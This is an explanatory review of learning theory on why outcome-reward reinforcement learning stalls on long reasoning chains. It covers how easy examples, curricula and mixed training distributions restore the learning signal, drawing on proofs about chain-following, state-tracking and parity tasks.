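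The same pattern appeared in practice. On a question-answering dataset called NarrativeQA, a small pretrained model reached an average training reward of 0.10 with reinforcement learning alone. Higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied outputs did not improve on this, but a round of supervised training beforehand raised the reward to 0.54. Even when that round used only 1% of the labelled questions and 40% of the usual training steps, the final reward was 96% as high as with the full round. Supervised training requires someone to write good answers for the model to imitate, whereas adding easy examples requires only a way to check the final answer.

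### The two-chain task

Ran-Milo and colleagues analyse the arrow problem with two chains of n letters each. The example at the start, with D→K→B→Q and A→F→M→T, is the case n = 4. The model writes one letter at a time, and the rollout ends when it writes the last letter of either chain. The reward is 1 if that letter belongs to the chain it started on, and 0 otherwise.

The proof that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't answer in one step uses the fact that such a transformer can compute no more than a type of circuit whose depth stays fixed as the input grows. Complexity theorists believe that these circuits can't multiply out a long sequence of rearrangements of five objects. Ran-Milo and colleagues convert that problem into asking whether a walk along a single path from letter s passes through letter t, and then convert this into a two-chain problem. They make two copies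 of the path and redirect the arrow leaving t in each copy so that it leads into the other copy. A walk that starts at s in the first copy then ends in the second copy exactly when it passes through t. A transformer that always named the right end could therefore solve the original problem too.

This result is weaker than it may sound, because it only rules out a perfect average reward. The guaranteed shortfall is 1/((2n)! · 2(n − 1)), or about 2 in 10^20 for n = 10. The limit also applies to transformers that may write any fixed number of intermediate steps.

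If the number of written steps can grow with the chain, one layer is enough. At each step, the layer puts most of its attention on the arrow that leaves the current letter and copies the letter at the arrow's head. But since the reward depends only on the last letter, much slower procedures can score just as well. Suppose a model stays on its chain but moves forward with probability 1/4 and backward with probability 3/4, except at the first letter, where it always moves forward. On a chain of ten letters, it always ends at the right one, but takes an average of 29,505 steps instead of nine. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that a single layer can get arbitrarily close to full reward with arbitrarily long rollouts. Since the best possible reward is the same for direct and indirect routes, any preference for the direct one must come from the training process.

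### Simplicity mass and the two theorems

An easy example here has just as many arrows as a hard one, but its starting letter is closer to the end of its chain. The simplicity mass at distance s counts the examples that start at most s steps from the end. For n = 10, the number of steps ranges from one to nine, and four possible training sets look like this:

| Steps needed in the training examples | Simplicity mass at s = 2 | Simplicity mass at s = 6 |
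| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 9, all equally common | 2/9 | 6/9 |
| 7 to 9 only | 0 | 0 |
| Half 1 or 2, half 7 to 9 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 or 2 only | 1 | 1 |

The theorems describe what happens as n grows. "Easy" then means within a fixed number of steps s, and "hard" means more than a fixed fraction a of the whole chain. If the simplicity mass at distance s is c, and it is still c at distance an (rounded up), then after a training time of order

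n² / (c ε²)

every step the model takes is a forward step with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds from every starting letter, including distances that never occurred in training. In the table, the last two rows have this form.

If the simplicity mass at distance a·n is zero, as in the second row, the model hardly changes for a long time. At any training time shorter than ε² · e^(κn), where κ is a constant that does not depend on n, the probability of any set of rollouts differs by less than ε from its value in the base model. This holds on every test set, so a model trained only on long chains does not even get better at one-step chains in that time.

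Doubling n multiplies the time in the success theorem by four but squares the exponential factor in the other theorem. The share of easy examples, c, matters much less, since reducing it from 50% to 1% makes the bound only 50 times larger. The guarantee covers each step separately, so following a whole chain with a failure rate of at most δ requires ε to be about δ/n. The time then grows as n⁴/(cδ²), which is longer but still polynomial.

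### Why one long jump ruins a rollout

The proofs of both theorems treat the rollout as a random walk on the two chains. The transformer in the proof scores each letter by adding up contributions from the arrows that contain it. An arrow contributes α to the letters at its two ends if it leaves the current letter, β if it leads into the current letter, and γ otherwise. Because the chains are random and the starting parameters treat all letters alike, training preserves this symmetry, so α, β and γ determine the whole policy. Raising α makes forward steps more likely, raising β makes backward steps more likely, and raising γ mostly spreads probability over the rest of the two chains.

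The other steps include switches to the other chain and what Ran-Milo and colleagues call long jumps, which change the distance to the end by two or more. A long jump is equally likely to land on a given position in the model's own chain or on the same position in the other chain, because the model can't tell them apart. Whatever the model does next, it is then equally likely to finish at the right end or the wrong one. Even if it follows every arrow correctly after the jump, it gets a reward only if it landed on its own chain, so on average the reward for those good steps cancels out.

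Let h be the probability that a long jump occurs before the rollout ends, and S the probability of reaching the right end if none does. Then

average reward = 1/2 + (1 − h)(S − 1/2)

A rollout that starts D steps from the end takes at least D steps. If each step carries a risk of at least q of a long jump, the chance of avoiding one, 1 − h, is at most (1 − q)^D. With q = 0.3, this bound is 49% for a rollout that starts two steps away, but only about 2 in 100 million for one that starts fifty steps away. The reward is then one half to many decimal places, and small changes in α, β and γ make almost no difference to it. Training therefore barely changes the parameters or the risk of a jump, and this continues for an exponentially long time.

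Close to the end, rollouts often finish without a jump. A forward step leaves fewer steps in which a jump could happen, so the reward rises with α. A backward step leaves more, so the reward falls as β grows. The reward also falls as γ grows, because jumps become more common. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that the reward changes in these directions for starts within a fixed distance of the end, provided the chains are long enough. The same α, β and γ apply at every other position, so a model that has learned to go forward from the last few letters also goes forward from the first one, much as the single parameter s carried over from short to long problems in the toy model.

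The hard examples play no part in this because their contribution to the gradient is exponentially small, and the proof works by showing that it can't disturb the contribution from the easy ones. The theorem also covers training on easy examples alone (c = 1). But on a richer arithmetic task, the same researchers report that training on only very easy examples failed, so the theorem probably makes extrapolation look easier than it is.

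The risk of jumping to another chain also explains why training favours the direct route. Each extra step is another chance to jump, so shorter routes succeed more often, even though the reward itself doesn't penalise length. This is why the theorem needs the base model to have some minimum probability of switching chains. A base model that never switched would already get full reward by any route, even one that wandered back and forth, so the reward would not favour a shorter one.

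### No reward and uninformative reward

Far from the end in the two-chain task, half of the rollouts succeed through lucky guesses, so the reward has a standard deviation of about 0.5, the largest possible for a reward of 0 or 1. The bound from Razin and colleagues therefore can't explain why the gradient vanishes in this task. The cause differs from that in the toy model, where the gradient vanished because almost every rollout failed.

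An identity in the proof by Ran-Milo and colleagues makes it possible to describe both situations at once. For each parameter, give every rollout a score that measures how strongly raising that parameter would make the rollout more likely. The gradient of the average reward is the covariance between the reward and this score. Any covariance is a product of three factors:

gradient = SD of the reward × SD of the score × correlation between them

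When almost all rollouts fail, the SD of the reward is close to zero. In the two-chain task, the correlation is close to zero instead, because a long jump has usually made the result a coin flip unrelated to the steps. The sources do not draw this distinction explicitly, but it affects what a trainer sees and which remedies can work.

A simplified walk shows the size of the effect. Each step goes forward with probability one half and is otherwise a long jump, which ends the attempt. In one version a jump always earns nothing, and in the other it earns a reward half the time, by a lucky guess. The exact gradient is only twice as large in the first version, but the number of rollouts needed to detect it differs much more. The table gives the number at which the random error in the estimated gradient is about as large as the gradient itself, if the trainer first subtracts the average reward.

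| Steps to the end | Average reward, guesses earn nothing | Rollouts needed | Average reward, guesses pay half the time | Rollouts needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 25% | 1 | 62.5% | 3 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 29 | 51.6% | 76 |
| 9 | 0.2% | 510 | 50.1% | 6,500 |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 1 million | 50.00005% | 5.5 billion |

Real successes are equally rare with or without lucky guesses, but with them, the real successes at twenty steps are hidden among hundreds of thousands of rewards for guessing. The amount of training needed grows roughly as 2^D without lucky guesses and 4^D with them, where D is the number of steps.

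The usual warning signs of a vanishing gradient only work when there is no reward. At a success rate of one half, fewer than 1% of groups of eight rollouts have identical rewards, so almost no GRPO groups are dead, and the updates are large but point in random directions. GRPO's division by the standard deviation (SD) of the reward also helps less when the model can guess. At twenty steps without guesses, this division would make the exact gradient about a thousand times larger, although in practice a group rarely contains the success it needs. With guesses, the SD is already one half, so the division only doubles the gradient.

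Giving the task more possible answers makes a guess less likely to be right, but may not remove the problem. At twenty steps, even if a guess is right only once in a thousand attempts, the model gets about a thousand rewards from lucky guesses for each one it gets by working through the steps. Easy examples help in both cases, because when the answer is only two steps away, a reward is common and closely related to what the model did.

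Vastola and colleagues' model with a small target is a clear example of learning without reward. If d is the initial distance from the target, measured in units of the target's effective width, learning time grows roughly as e^(d²/2)/d² when d is large. Going from d = 3 to d = 6 makes learning about 100,000 times slower. If the reward instead falls off gradually, so that every attempt is informative, learning time grows only with the logarithm of the distance. They also found that an agent penalized for effort may learn to give up, because the penalty has a gradient everywhere and the reward does not. In the two-chain task, no gradient pushes the model towards giving up, so it stays where it started.

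### What the theorems assume

The transformer in the two-chain proofs has one layer with linear attention, which omits the softmax normally used to weight positions. Training changes only the attention scores. The part that determines what the layer copies is fixed from the start and already encodes which two letters each arrow joins. The model can write only letters, and never the same one twice in a row. Ran-Milo and colleagues report that most of these restrictions did not matter in small experiments, but the theorems do not cover deeper networks.

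Both theorems also assume that training follows the exact gradient in tiny steps. This strengthens the failure theorem, because real training has to estimate an exponentially small gradient from noisy samples. It leaves a gap between the success theorem and practice, though probably a modest one, because the gradient from easy examples is large enough to estimate. Exact gradients don't guarantee fast learning in general. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) had already constructed a decision problem with only three actions in which policy gradient takes exponential time, even with exact gradients and a favourable start.

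A more demanding assumption is that the base model already prefers forward steps to backward ones by a fixed margin, however long the chains are. At each step, the model chooses among 19 letters on chains of ten letters and 1,999 on chains of 1,000, yet its probability of choosing the right one must stay at or above the same minimum. The theorem therefore shows that an outcome reward can strengthen a skill the model already has in a weak form, but does not guarantee that it would create the skill in a model without it. The margin also limits how hard an "easy" example can be. For one of the three numbers, the proof's lower bound on the gradient contains the margin raised to the power 2s − 1. With a margin of 0.3 and s = 5, that factor is about 0.00002, so the polynomial bound includes a constant factor that grows exponentially with s.

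The success theorem also excludes examples of intermediate difficulty. It requires the simplicity mass to be the same at distance s and at distance an, so there can be no examples in between. This rules out the first row of the table for n = 10, the most natural training set of the four. The proof bounds the useful gradient from below for starts near the end and bounds the gradient from above for starts very far away, but neither bound covers the middle. Ran-Milo and colleagues think the restriction is an artefact of their method, since models in their experiments also learned from sets that included intermediate examples. It would be surprising if such examples did harm here, because they require exactly the same steps.

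The failure theorem covers only training sets that are drawn from this family of two-chain problems and contain no example within distance an, so other ways of arranging the data might still work. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* allows a wider range of difficulties in a related task with a single chain. It finds that the gaps between difficulty levels matter, but its network starts with a fixed module that already carries out each step correctly.

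## Proofs about gaps: how far apart easy and hard examples can be

The success theorem for the two-chain task excludes examples of intermediate difficulty, so it doesn't show how much the distance between easy and hard examples matters. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* studies this question for a task with a single chain (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program can check). Its training sets contain chains of several lengths, each a fixed multiple of the one before. The paper proves that outcome rewards can teach a model even the longest chains in polynomial time. The size of the multiple determines whether progress is steady or comes in sudden jumps after long stalls.

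### What the model knows and what it has to learn

A regular icosahedron, the solid with twenty triangular faces, has 60 rotations that leave its outline unchanged. If every face has a different colour, these rotations give 60 distinct orientations. Suppose a model is given a starting orientation and a list of L rotations, and has to find the final orientation. It writes down the orientation after each rotation and gets a reward of 1 if the last one is right. This is a small case of state tracking. The theorems cover tasks with N states and N moves, in which exactly one move leads from any state to any other, and describe what happens as N grows.

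The paper assumes that, for chains of any fixed length, using the listed moves in a different order or repeating some of them almost never leads to the same final state. Without this assumption, a right answer might not show that the model had applied the moves in order. If the moves were additions on a clock face, for example, every order would give the same total.

Each move in the question and each step of the answer has a label. A fixed rule, unknown to the model, pairs each step label with the label of the move that belongs to that step. Because the labels change at random from question to question, short questions eventually cover the whole rule, so short chains can teach the model something about long ones.

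The transformer has one attention layer, followed by a module that takes a state and one move and outputs the next state almost without error. This module is frozen, and it represents what a pretrained model might already know. Training changes only the attention layer, which starts by weighting all L moves equally and has to learn to find the right one at each step. Assuming a pretrained module is reasonable because *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) had already shown that supervised training on written-out steps can teach a one-layer transformer this kind of task.

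### The critical length

With equal weights, the frozen module receives a blend of all the moves instead of a single one. The state that the right move leads to then gets a score of N^(C·a), where a is the share of attention on that move and C is a constant that measures how strongly the module responds. The other listed moves get scores by the same formula, each with its own share of attention. Every state that no listed move leads to gets a score of 1. Dividing by the total turns the scores into probabilities. For C = 10 and N = 1,000, an untrained attention layer gives these values:

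| Moves in the list | Chance of the right next state | Chance of a state that no listed move leads to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 20% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 20 | 2% | 61% |
| 40 | 0.5% | 81% |

With five moves, the model in effect applies one of them at random, but with forty, each move contributes so little to the blend that the model mostly outputs arbitrary states.

The first theorem covers chains of up to C steps. If every training example has the same length in this range, REINFORCE brings the reward close to 1 in a polynomial number of updates, and almost all of the attention ends up on the right move. The theorem holds the length fixed while N grows, so it treats any factor that depends only on the length as a constant. Even chains in this range can be hard to solve at first. In the example above, a model with ten moves to apply starts with about a one in 26 billion chance of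 getting every step right.

For chains longer than 2C, the average reward at the start is about 1/N, the same as blind guessing, and the gradient is exponentially small in L. The gradient stays that small until at least one attention score has risen from 0 to 0.01, so even with exact gradients, training needs exponentially many small updates to get that far. The theorems don't cover lengths between C and 2C.

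Supervised training on the individual steps avoids this flat region. The trainer gives the model the correct current state, asks for the next one and corrects it immediately, so a mistake at one step doesn't affect training on the next. The starting gradient then shrinks only in proportion to 1/L. The paper proves that this works for lengths up to a power of log N, which exceeds any fixed C once N is large enough. The time bound contains the same large power of N as the bound for short chains, so the advantage is a starting gradient large enough to learn from.

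The remaining theorems return to outcome rewards but mix chains of different lengths. The shortest chains have C steps, and each subsequent length is R times the previous one, up to the longest the task allows. All lengths are equally common throughout training. The paper proves that REINFORCE learns the longest chains in polynomial time, whether R is a fixed number of at least 2 or grows with N.

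### Where the learning signal comes from

The proofs depend on a formula for the gradient. Let D be the margin of a single step, which is the probability of the right next state minus the probability of a state that no listed move leads to. Once the model rarely confuses one listed move with another, the gradient from chains of length L is proportional to

D^L (1 − D)

A simplified case shows why. Suppose the model never applies a wrong move from the list. Each step then works like a biased coin: with probability D the model makes the right move, and otherwise it names one of the N states completely at random. After one random step, the rest of the chain can't recover the lost information, and the final answer is right with probability 1/N. The average reward is therefore

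1/N + (1 − 1/N) D^L

Now suppose that one particular step is known to be right. The other L − 1 steps must still go well, so the chance of success is the same expression with D^(L−1) in place of D^L. The difference is (1 − 1/N) D^(L−1) (1 − D). REINFORCE strengthens the right step in proportion to this difference multiplied by the probability of making that step, which is close to D when N is large. The product is approximately D^L (1 − D). Lucky guesses contribute 1/N to both expressions and cancel out, so on average the model learns nothing from them. The full proof uses Fourier analysis on groups to show that wrong moves from the list don't invalidate this calculation.

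This is the gradient of the one-parameter toy model without the factor of L, which is missing because the paper divides each chain's gradient by the chain's length. The term D^L keeps the gradient from a long chain small until the model is nearly perfect at single steps, and the term 1 − D shrinks it again once there is little left to learn.

### The handoff

Suppose the model has nearly mastered chains of length L and the next length in the mixture is L'. For the shorter chains, D^L is close to 1, so their gradient is about 1 − D. For the longer chains, the gradient depends mainly on whether D^L' has become large enough to matter. The longer chains take over when the two are about equal:

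D^L' = 1 − D

In the paper, the D on the left is for the longer chains and the D on the right is for the shorter ones. The margin is lower for longer chains because attention must pick one move from a longer list. The table uses a single D for both as a first approximation.

| Next length L' | D at the handoff | Signal left from the short chains, 1 − D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.835 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.967 | 0.03 |
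| 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.005 |

If the training set contains only five-step and thousand-step chains, the model must keep improving on the five-step ones until their signal falls to about a thirtieth of what it would be when ten-step chains took over, had the set included them. Training slows as it approaches that point, because each improvement in D weakens the signal for the next one.

Sampling would probably make this worse than it is with the exact gradients used in the theorems. At D = 0.995, the model solves a five-step chain about 97.5% of the time, so about 82% of GRPO groups of eight rollouts would contain only successes and contribute nothing to the gradient. At D = 0.835, fewer than 2% of groups would have identical rewards.

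Using a single D hides why intermediate lengths help, because it gives all lengths the same margin, so they would all lose their signal at the same time. A model that is just becoming able to handle 100-step chains makes hardly any mistakes on 5-step chains but still makes some on 50-step chains. The 50-step chains therefore still provide a strong signal when learning the 100-step chains requires it.

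The attention formula shows how much this depends on the ratio between lengths. If the right move has w times the weight of each wrong one, its share of attention on a chain of L steps is w/(w + L − 1). The frozen module starts to recognise a move when this share reaches about 1/C, which on a chain of R·L steps requires w to be about R·L/C. The same w gives the right move a share of roughly R/(R + C) on a chain of L steps. The larger this share is, the fewer mistakes there are to learn from.

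The theorems turn this into bounds on the length of the stall between mastering one length (an average reward of 99%) and making visible progress on the next (1%). For C = 10, leaving out logarithms and a factor common to all the rows, they are:

| Ratio R between lengths | Attention on the right move in the shorter chain | Length of the stall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 17% | at most about N^0.67 |
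| 10 | 50% | at most about N^4 |
| Grows with N | close to 100% | about N^9 |

### Relay and plateau

The paper describes the process as a relay when R is a moderate constant. The next length starts to improve while the previous one still has a useful gradient, and the two improve together for a while. The reward curves rise in order of length, with only short stalls between them.

When R is large, the reward on the next length stays near zero for a long time and then rises from 1% to 99% in comparatively few updates. The paper compares this to grokking, where a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. The jump is abrupt because the probability of a correct step depends exponentially on attention, and the long chains supply a strong gradient of their own as soon as the model begins to solve them.

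During the plateau, the short chains continue to sharpen the attention layer even though their reward has stopped visibly rising. Removing them at that point would take away nearly all of the remaining signal. A trainer who watches only the rewards could easily conclude that the short chains had become useless, because the reward is flat near 100% for short chains and near zero for long ones. Flat rewards aren't evidence of hidden progress either, since they would look the same if the model had stopped learning.

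Adding intermediate lengths reduces each length's share of the training data, but it lowers the bound on each stall by much more. Getting from 10 steps to 1,000 takes three lengths at a ratio of 10 (10, 100 and 1,000) and eight at a ratio of 2. Each length's share falls from a third to an eighth, while the bound on each stall falls from N^4 to N^0.67. A model trained on a mixture with large gaps still learns in polynomial time, but this guarantee has little practical value because N^9 is 10^27 when N = 1,000.

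The theorems don't give a ratio at which the relay stops working. The plateau result requires R to grow with N, and the relay result gives only an upper bound on the stall for a fixed R. Whether a ratio of 3 or 7 is too large for a given model has to be tested by experiment. The paper also notes that it varies only length. In practice, hard problems may require rarer skills than easy ones, or planning and search, and adding examples of graded lengths wouldn't necessarily help with those.

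### Explicit schedules and the feedback they need

An explicit schedule controls the gaps directly. *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that must make k choices in a row, each among about d items. In the parity task, for example, it chooses which bit to multiply in next. As in state tracking, a frozen module carries out the operation itself. The base model chooses uniformly among the permitted items, so it produces the whole correct chain with probability about 1/d^(k+1). The exponent is k+1 rather than k because the model must also stop at the right point.

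The analysis compares a depth-increasing schedule with a hint-decreasing one. In the depth-increasing schedule, the trainer cuts off the model's attempt after one step in the first stage, two in the second, and so on, and checks each result against the right answer for that number of steps. In the hint-decreasing schedule, the trainer supplies the correct beginning of the solution, which gets shorter at every stage, and asks the model only to finish it.

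With either schedule, about (k + 1)d² samples are enough, while training directly on the full task takes at least about d^(2k+2). For d = 100 and k = 10, ignoring constants and logarithms, these come to 110,000 and 10^44 samples. The exponents differ because detecting a difference of size g between two success rates takes about 1/g² samples. On the full task, choosing the right first item raises the success rate by only about 1/d^(k+1), because the remaining choices are still random. In a one-step stage, it raises the rate by about 1/d. The theorem covers direct training with only one large gradient step, and each schedule with one step per stage, so direct training with many small steps might still need fewer samples.

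Bu and colleagues describe this feedback as outcome-only, since the checker uses only the last token before the model stops. But the checker needs the right answer after every number of steps, and the version with hints also needs correct partial solutions. Ran-Milo and colleagues argue that the learner effectively gets feedback for partial progress. How much this matters depends on the task. A program can often compute the answer to a shortened chain of arithmetic, but for parity the trainer would already have to know some of the hidden bits. The mixture theorems for state tracking require only the final answer to each complete problem, and no one has to decide when to move on to longer problems.

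The tasks also differ in the kind of gap that training can cross. In the task that Bu and colleagues analyse, every additional step depends on a new hidden choice that can't be learned from shorter chains. They calculate that a stage that adds p steps needs about d^(2p) samples, so the number of samples rises exponentially with p. In state tracking, short chains already cover the whole pairing rule, and longer chains only require the model to apply it more reliably. The bound on the stall therefore depends on the ratio between the chain lengths, and is the same for going from 500 steps to 1,000 as for going from 10 to 20.

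Huang and colleagues prove that repeatedly doubling the chain length also works with supervised training. They consider a version of state tracking in which many different moves lead from one state to the same next state, much as many ways of shuffling a deck put the third card in fifth place. After training on short chains, the transformer can solve chains that are longer by at most a constant factor. They therefore have it write out solutions to chains twice as long and then train it on those solutions. After a number of rounds proportional to log N, it can solve the longest chains. It needs correct written steps from outside only at the beginning.

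### How the two reinforcement learning proofs compare

The two groups who proved theorems about outcome rewards and chain length have each commented on the other's work. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* describes the two-chain result as closely related, but limited to asymptotic guarantees, infinitely small training steps and fixed conditions on the data. Its own analysis follows training from start to finish with steps of finite size, and shows when the reward jumps.

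Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that the state-tracking paper allows a less restricted range of difficulties. Their main reservation is about the frozen module, because a model that can already perform each step only has to learn to apply the steps in order. They also note that in their own task, the model comes to prefer direct routes. In state tracking, the number of steps is fixed in advance, so a model cannot take an indirect route.

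Both descriptions are broadly fair, but they exaggerate the difference. The two-chain theorem does include an explicit training time. Its transformer also has a fixed component, so in both proofs training changes only the attention scores, and both assume exact gradients. The proofs differ more in how the model starts. The two-chain model must start with a preference for forward steps, while the state-tracking model starts with no preference among the listed moves but can already carry out any of them almost perfectly.

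Their results on large gaps are also compatible. The two-chain training sets can skip from chains of a few steps to chains whose length is a fixed fraction of n, so the ratio between the two lengths grows with n. In that case, requiring the model to follow a whole chain reliably raises the bound on training time from order n² to order n⁴. This increase probably has the same cause as the plateau in state tracking, since the model learns less and less from the easy examples as it approaches perfect performance on them.

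## Theory of the mismatch: when training on a different distribution helps or costs

In all of these proofs, adding examples easier than those the model must ultimately solve makes training succeed where it would otherwise fail. This goes against a standard expectation in machine learning that training and test examples should come from the same distribution. As Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2026) explain in *Beyond Discrepancy*, learning theory usually bounds a model's performance on the test distribution by how far the training distribution differs from it, so any difference weakens the guarantee.

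The standard expectation is reasonable because a rule that fits enough examples from the test distribution will probably fit new ones too, provided there aren't too many rules to choose from. For instance, there are 17 trillion possible parities of ten bits out of 100, and each uniformly random string rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones. After 54 strings, the chance that any wrong parity still fits is about one in a thousand. Easy examples could hardly improve on that. But the argument assumes that training can find the rule that fits, and gradient descent gets almost no signal from such strings, however many there are.

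### Positive distribution shift

Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning*, study cases where training on a different distribution makes learning easier. They argue that the main benefit is in computing time, not in the number of examples. In their definition, D is the test distribution, D′ is the training distribution, and f gives the labels in both, so only the choice of questions differs. A learning method succeeds with D′ if, for every ε > 0, it can take m(ε) examples from D′ and produce, within time T(ε), a predictor with

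average error on D ≤ lowest error possible within the class of functions + ε

The shift is useful when m and T are polynomial for D′ but no polynomial-time method is known for D.

If the trainer can choose D′ based on f, the trainer can cheat by encoding f in D′. Suppose f has a description of r bits. The trainer picks one input for each bit and makes it appear with probability 3/(5r) if the bit is 1 and 2/(5r) if it is 0. A learner can then recover the description by counting how often each input appears, without using any labels. Medvedev, Attias and colleagues prove that gradient descent on a specially built network can learn any function computed by a polynomial-size circuit in this way. They don't consider this a useful method, and they leave open whether ordinary gradient descent on an ordinary network could learn all such functions from a well-chosen D′.

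In a stricter version, D′ may depend on D and on the type of task, but not on f. For parity, they use a mixture in which half of the strings are uniform and the other half are nearly all +1, with each bit equal to −1 with probability 1/d. An efficient algorithm can then learn any parity over d bits, for any test distribution, from about

d² log(2d/ε) / (1 − 2η)²

examples, where η is the share of wrong labels. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm that can do this from uniform strings alone when some labels are wrong.

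They also tested an ordinary two-layer network on a parity of 25 bits out of 50. In the biased half of the mixture, the average string contained a single −1, compared with 25 in a uniform string. After a million training steps, only the network trained on the mixture did well on uniform strings. Biased strings alone were not enough, as in Cornacchia and Mossel's experiment. The corresponding theorem for gradient descent covers a modified training method and a similar mixture. It requires on the order of d⁹ examples, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ for d = 50, while the experiment used 64 million.

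Medvedev, Attias and colleagues argue that Cornacchia and Mossel's method depends on the overall distribution and that its two-stage order is not essential. This fits the earlier finding that ordering helps mainly when easy examples are very rare.

Easy examples can't help with every task. Medvedev, Attias and colleagues prove that choosing D′ without knowing f, possibly at random, is about as powerful as getting answers to a list of questions written in advance. Earlier work in cryptography showed that some functions with small circuits are hard to learn even for a learner that can choose each question after seeing the previous answers. For those functions, no training distribution will help unless the person who chooses it already knows something about f.

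### Is gradient descent to blame?

Training on a different distribution may help with parities only by making up for a poor learning algorithm, since Gaussian elimination can learn a parity from uniform strings if all the labels are right. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (Pérez-Guijarro, 2025) shows that, if one-way functions exist, there are tasks that no efficient learner can learn from the test distribution but that one can learn from a different distribution. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of cryptography assumes they exist.

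The proof starts with a family of functions on n-bit inputs, each with a secret n-bit key. Anyone who has the key can compute the function quickly. Without it, an efficient learner can predict the outputs for random inputs no better than it could predict coin flips. Pérez-Guijarro then changes each function on n special inputs so that their outputs together give the key. With n = 100, a uniformly random input is special less than once in 10^28 draws, so training on the test distribution still reveals nothing useful. If the trainer instead draws only from the special inputs, the learner sees them all after about 520 examples on average, and can then use the key to compute the function on any input.

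Without the time limit, the gap would disappear. The family contains at most 2^n functions, so a polynomial number of ordinary examples would determine the right one, just as 54 strings determine a parity. Pérez-Guijarro acknowledges that the construction is contrived, because a few questions are far more informative than the rest, and asks whether more natural ones exist. Parity with some wrong labels looks like a good candidate, since the half-and-half mixture makes it easy to learn and uniform strings probably don't. It doesn't strictly qualify, because the theorem's definitions assume correct labels.

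### One mixture instead of stages

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, study a different kind of easy example, in which some of the steps are already written out. By internalization they mean that a network that first needs many written steps learns to give the same answer in fewer. Someone has to supply the steps, so the network isn't learning from final answers alone, but the setup allows a direct comparison between a staged curriculum and a mixture.

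Their theorem covers the staged version, for a parity of k bits out of d. In the first stage, a simplified one-layer transformer is trained on all the running products (the first relevant bit, the product of the first two, and so on) and learns to write them in order. Each later stage removes the earliest remaining product, so the model has to produce the next one directly. By stage t, its attention picks out the first t − 1 relevant bits, so it has only one new bit to find. After k stages, it gives the final answer without writing any steps. Each stage takes about d updates on a batch of about d³ examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. A fixed component of the transformer turns a sum into odd or even, so training only has to find the right bits.

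Tsilivis and colleagues then replaced the stages with a single mixture. They didn't prove that this works, but they tested it on a parity of 12 bits out of 25 with 10% of the labels wrong. The input included 11 running products as hints, and they replaced the last r of these with random noise, with r from 0 to 11. The network then had to multiply r + 1 bits into the last good hint, so the chain length ranged from 1 to 12. The final test had no useful hints.

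All three training methods ran for 600,000 steps. Training only on examples without hints, like those in the test, failed, while the curriculum and the mixture both succeeded. The mixture succeeded even though only about 50,000 of its steps, a twelfth of the total, used test-like examples. The other 550,000 used examples from a different distribution.

A mixture also worked for transformers that had to keep a running total modulo n over a list of numbers. Each example included a token specifying the length of the answer, so the same model could either answer at once or write out every step. Tsilivis and colleagues list practical advantages of the mixture, such as not having to choose a schedule. As the curriculum removed written steps, the model became less accurate on lists with unusually large numbers, probably because it had learned shortcuts, but a model trained on the mixture could recover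 better accuracy on such lists by writing out all the steps.

### A mismatch can help even without a shared skill

In these examples, the easy data help because they reveal something about the hard task. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Shift is Good*, show that a mismatch can help even when the parts of a test have nothing in common. In their example, a history exam is 90% European and 10% Chinese. A student has 100 hours to study, and the error rate on each subject is one divided by the hours spent on it. If the student spends a share q of the time on European history, the overall error is

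0.9/(100q) + 0.1/(100(1 − q))

Dividing study time in the same proportions as the exam (q = 0.9) gives an error of 2.0%, while the best division (q = 0.75) gives 1.6%. The last few hours of European history bring little improvement because the student already knows that subject well. The best study times are proportional to the square roots of the exam shares, and √0.9 is three times √0.1, so the best split is 3 to 1. More generally, if the error falls as 1/n^α, the best times are proportional to the exam shares raised to the power 1/(α + 1).

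This also happens beyond the example. For a test with at least three independent parts, they prove that some mismatched training mixture beats the matched one for almost every set of test proportions, as long as practice affects the error on at least one part. So the standard expectation can fail even when we consider only what the data determine. *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (2026) finds another such case in a regression problem, where examples from a shifted distribution can be more informative about the target than the same number of target examples, because the shifted examples give more weight to the target's fine detail.

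The gains are much smaller than those from restoring a vanished gradient, but they also appear in multi-step problems. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues trained a small transformer to apply a chain of 10 to 50 operations to a digit. Some operations were common and others rare, and the training examples included worked solutions, so every step had its own training signal. They then replaced 30% of the data with one-step examples in which all operations were equally common. On chains of 30, the model reached an error of 12% after 1.6 billion tokens instead of 4.1 billion. The one-step examples helped because they gave the model more practice on rare operations, not because they were short. This practice helps a lot because a long chain is likely to contain at least one rare operation, and a single mistake makes the answer wrong.

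### What easy examples cost

Easy examples take up training time that could go to hard ones. This does almost no harm while the hard examples have no usable gradient. It slows learning when the model has learned the shared step but still lacks a skill that only hard examples require, such as keeping track of many intermediate results.

A made-up example illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the model must first learn a shared step, which takes time a if it trains only on easy examples. It must then learn a skill found only in hard examples, which takes time b if it trains only on those. In a fixed mixture with a share p of easy examples, each part takes longer because only some of the data helps with it, so the total time is

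a/p + b/(1 − p)

This is the exam formula again, with different numbers. Setting the derivative to zero gives a/p² = b/(1 − p)², so the best share is

p = √a / (√a + √b)

and the shortest total time is (√a + √b)². For a = 1 and b = 4:

| Training data | Time for the shared step | Time for the hard-only skill | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% easy | 10 | 4.4 | 14.4 |
| One third easy (the best fixed mix) | 3 | 6 | 9 |
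| Half easy | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 90% easy | 1.1 | 40 | 41.1 |
| All easy, then all hard | 1 | 4 | 5 |

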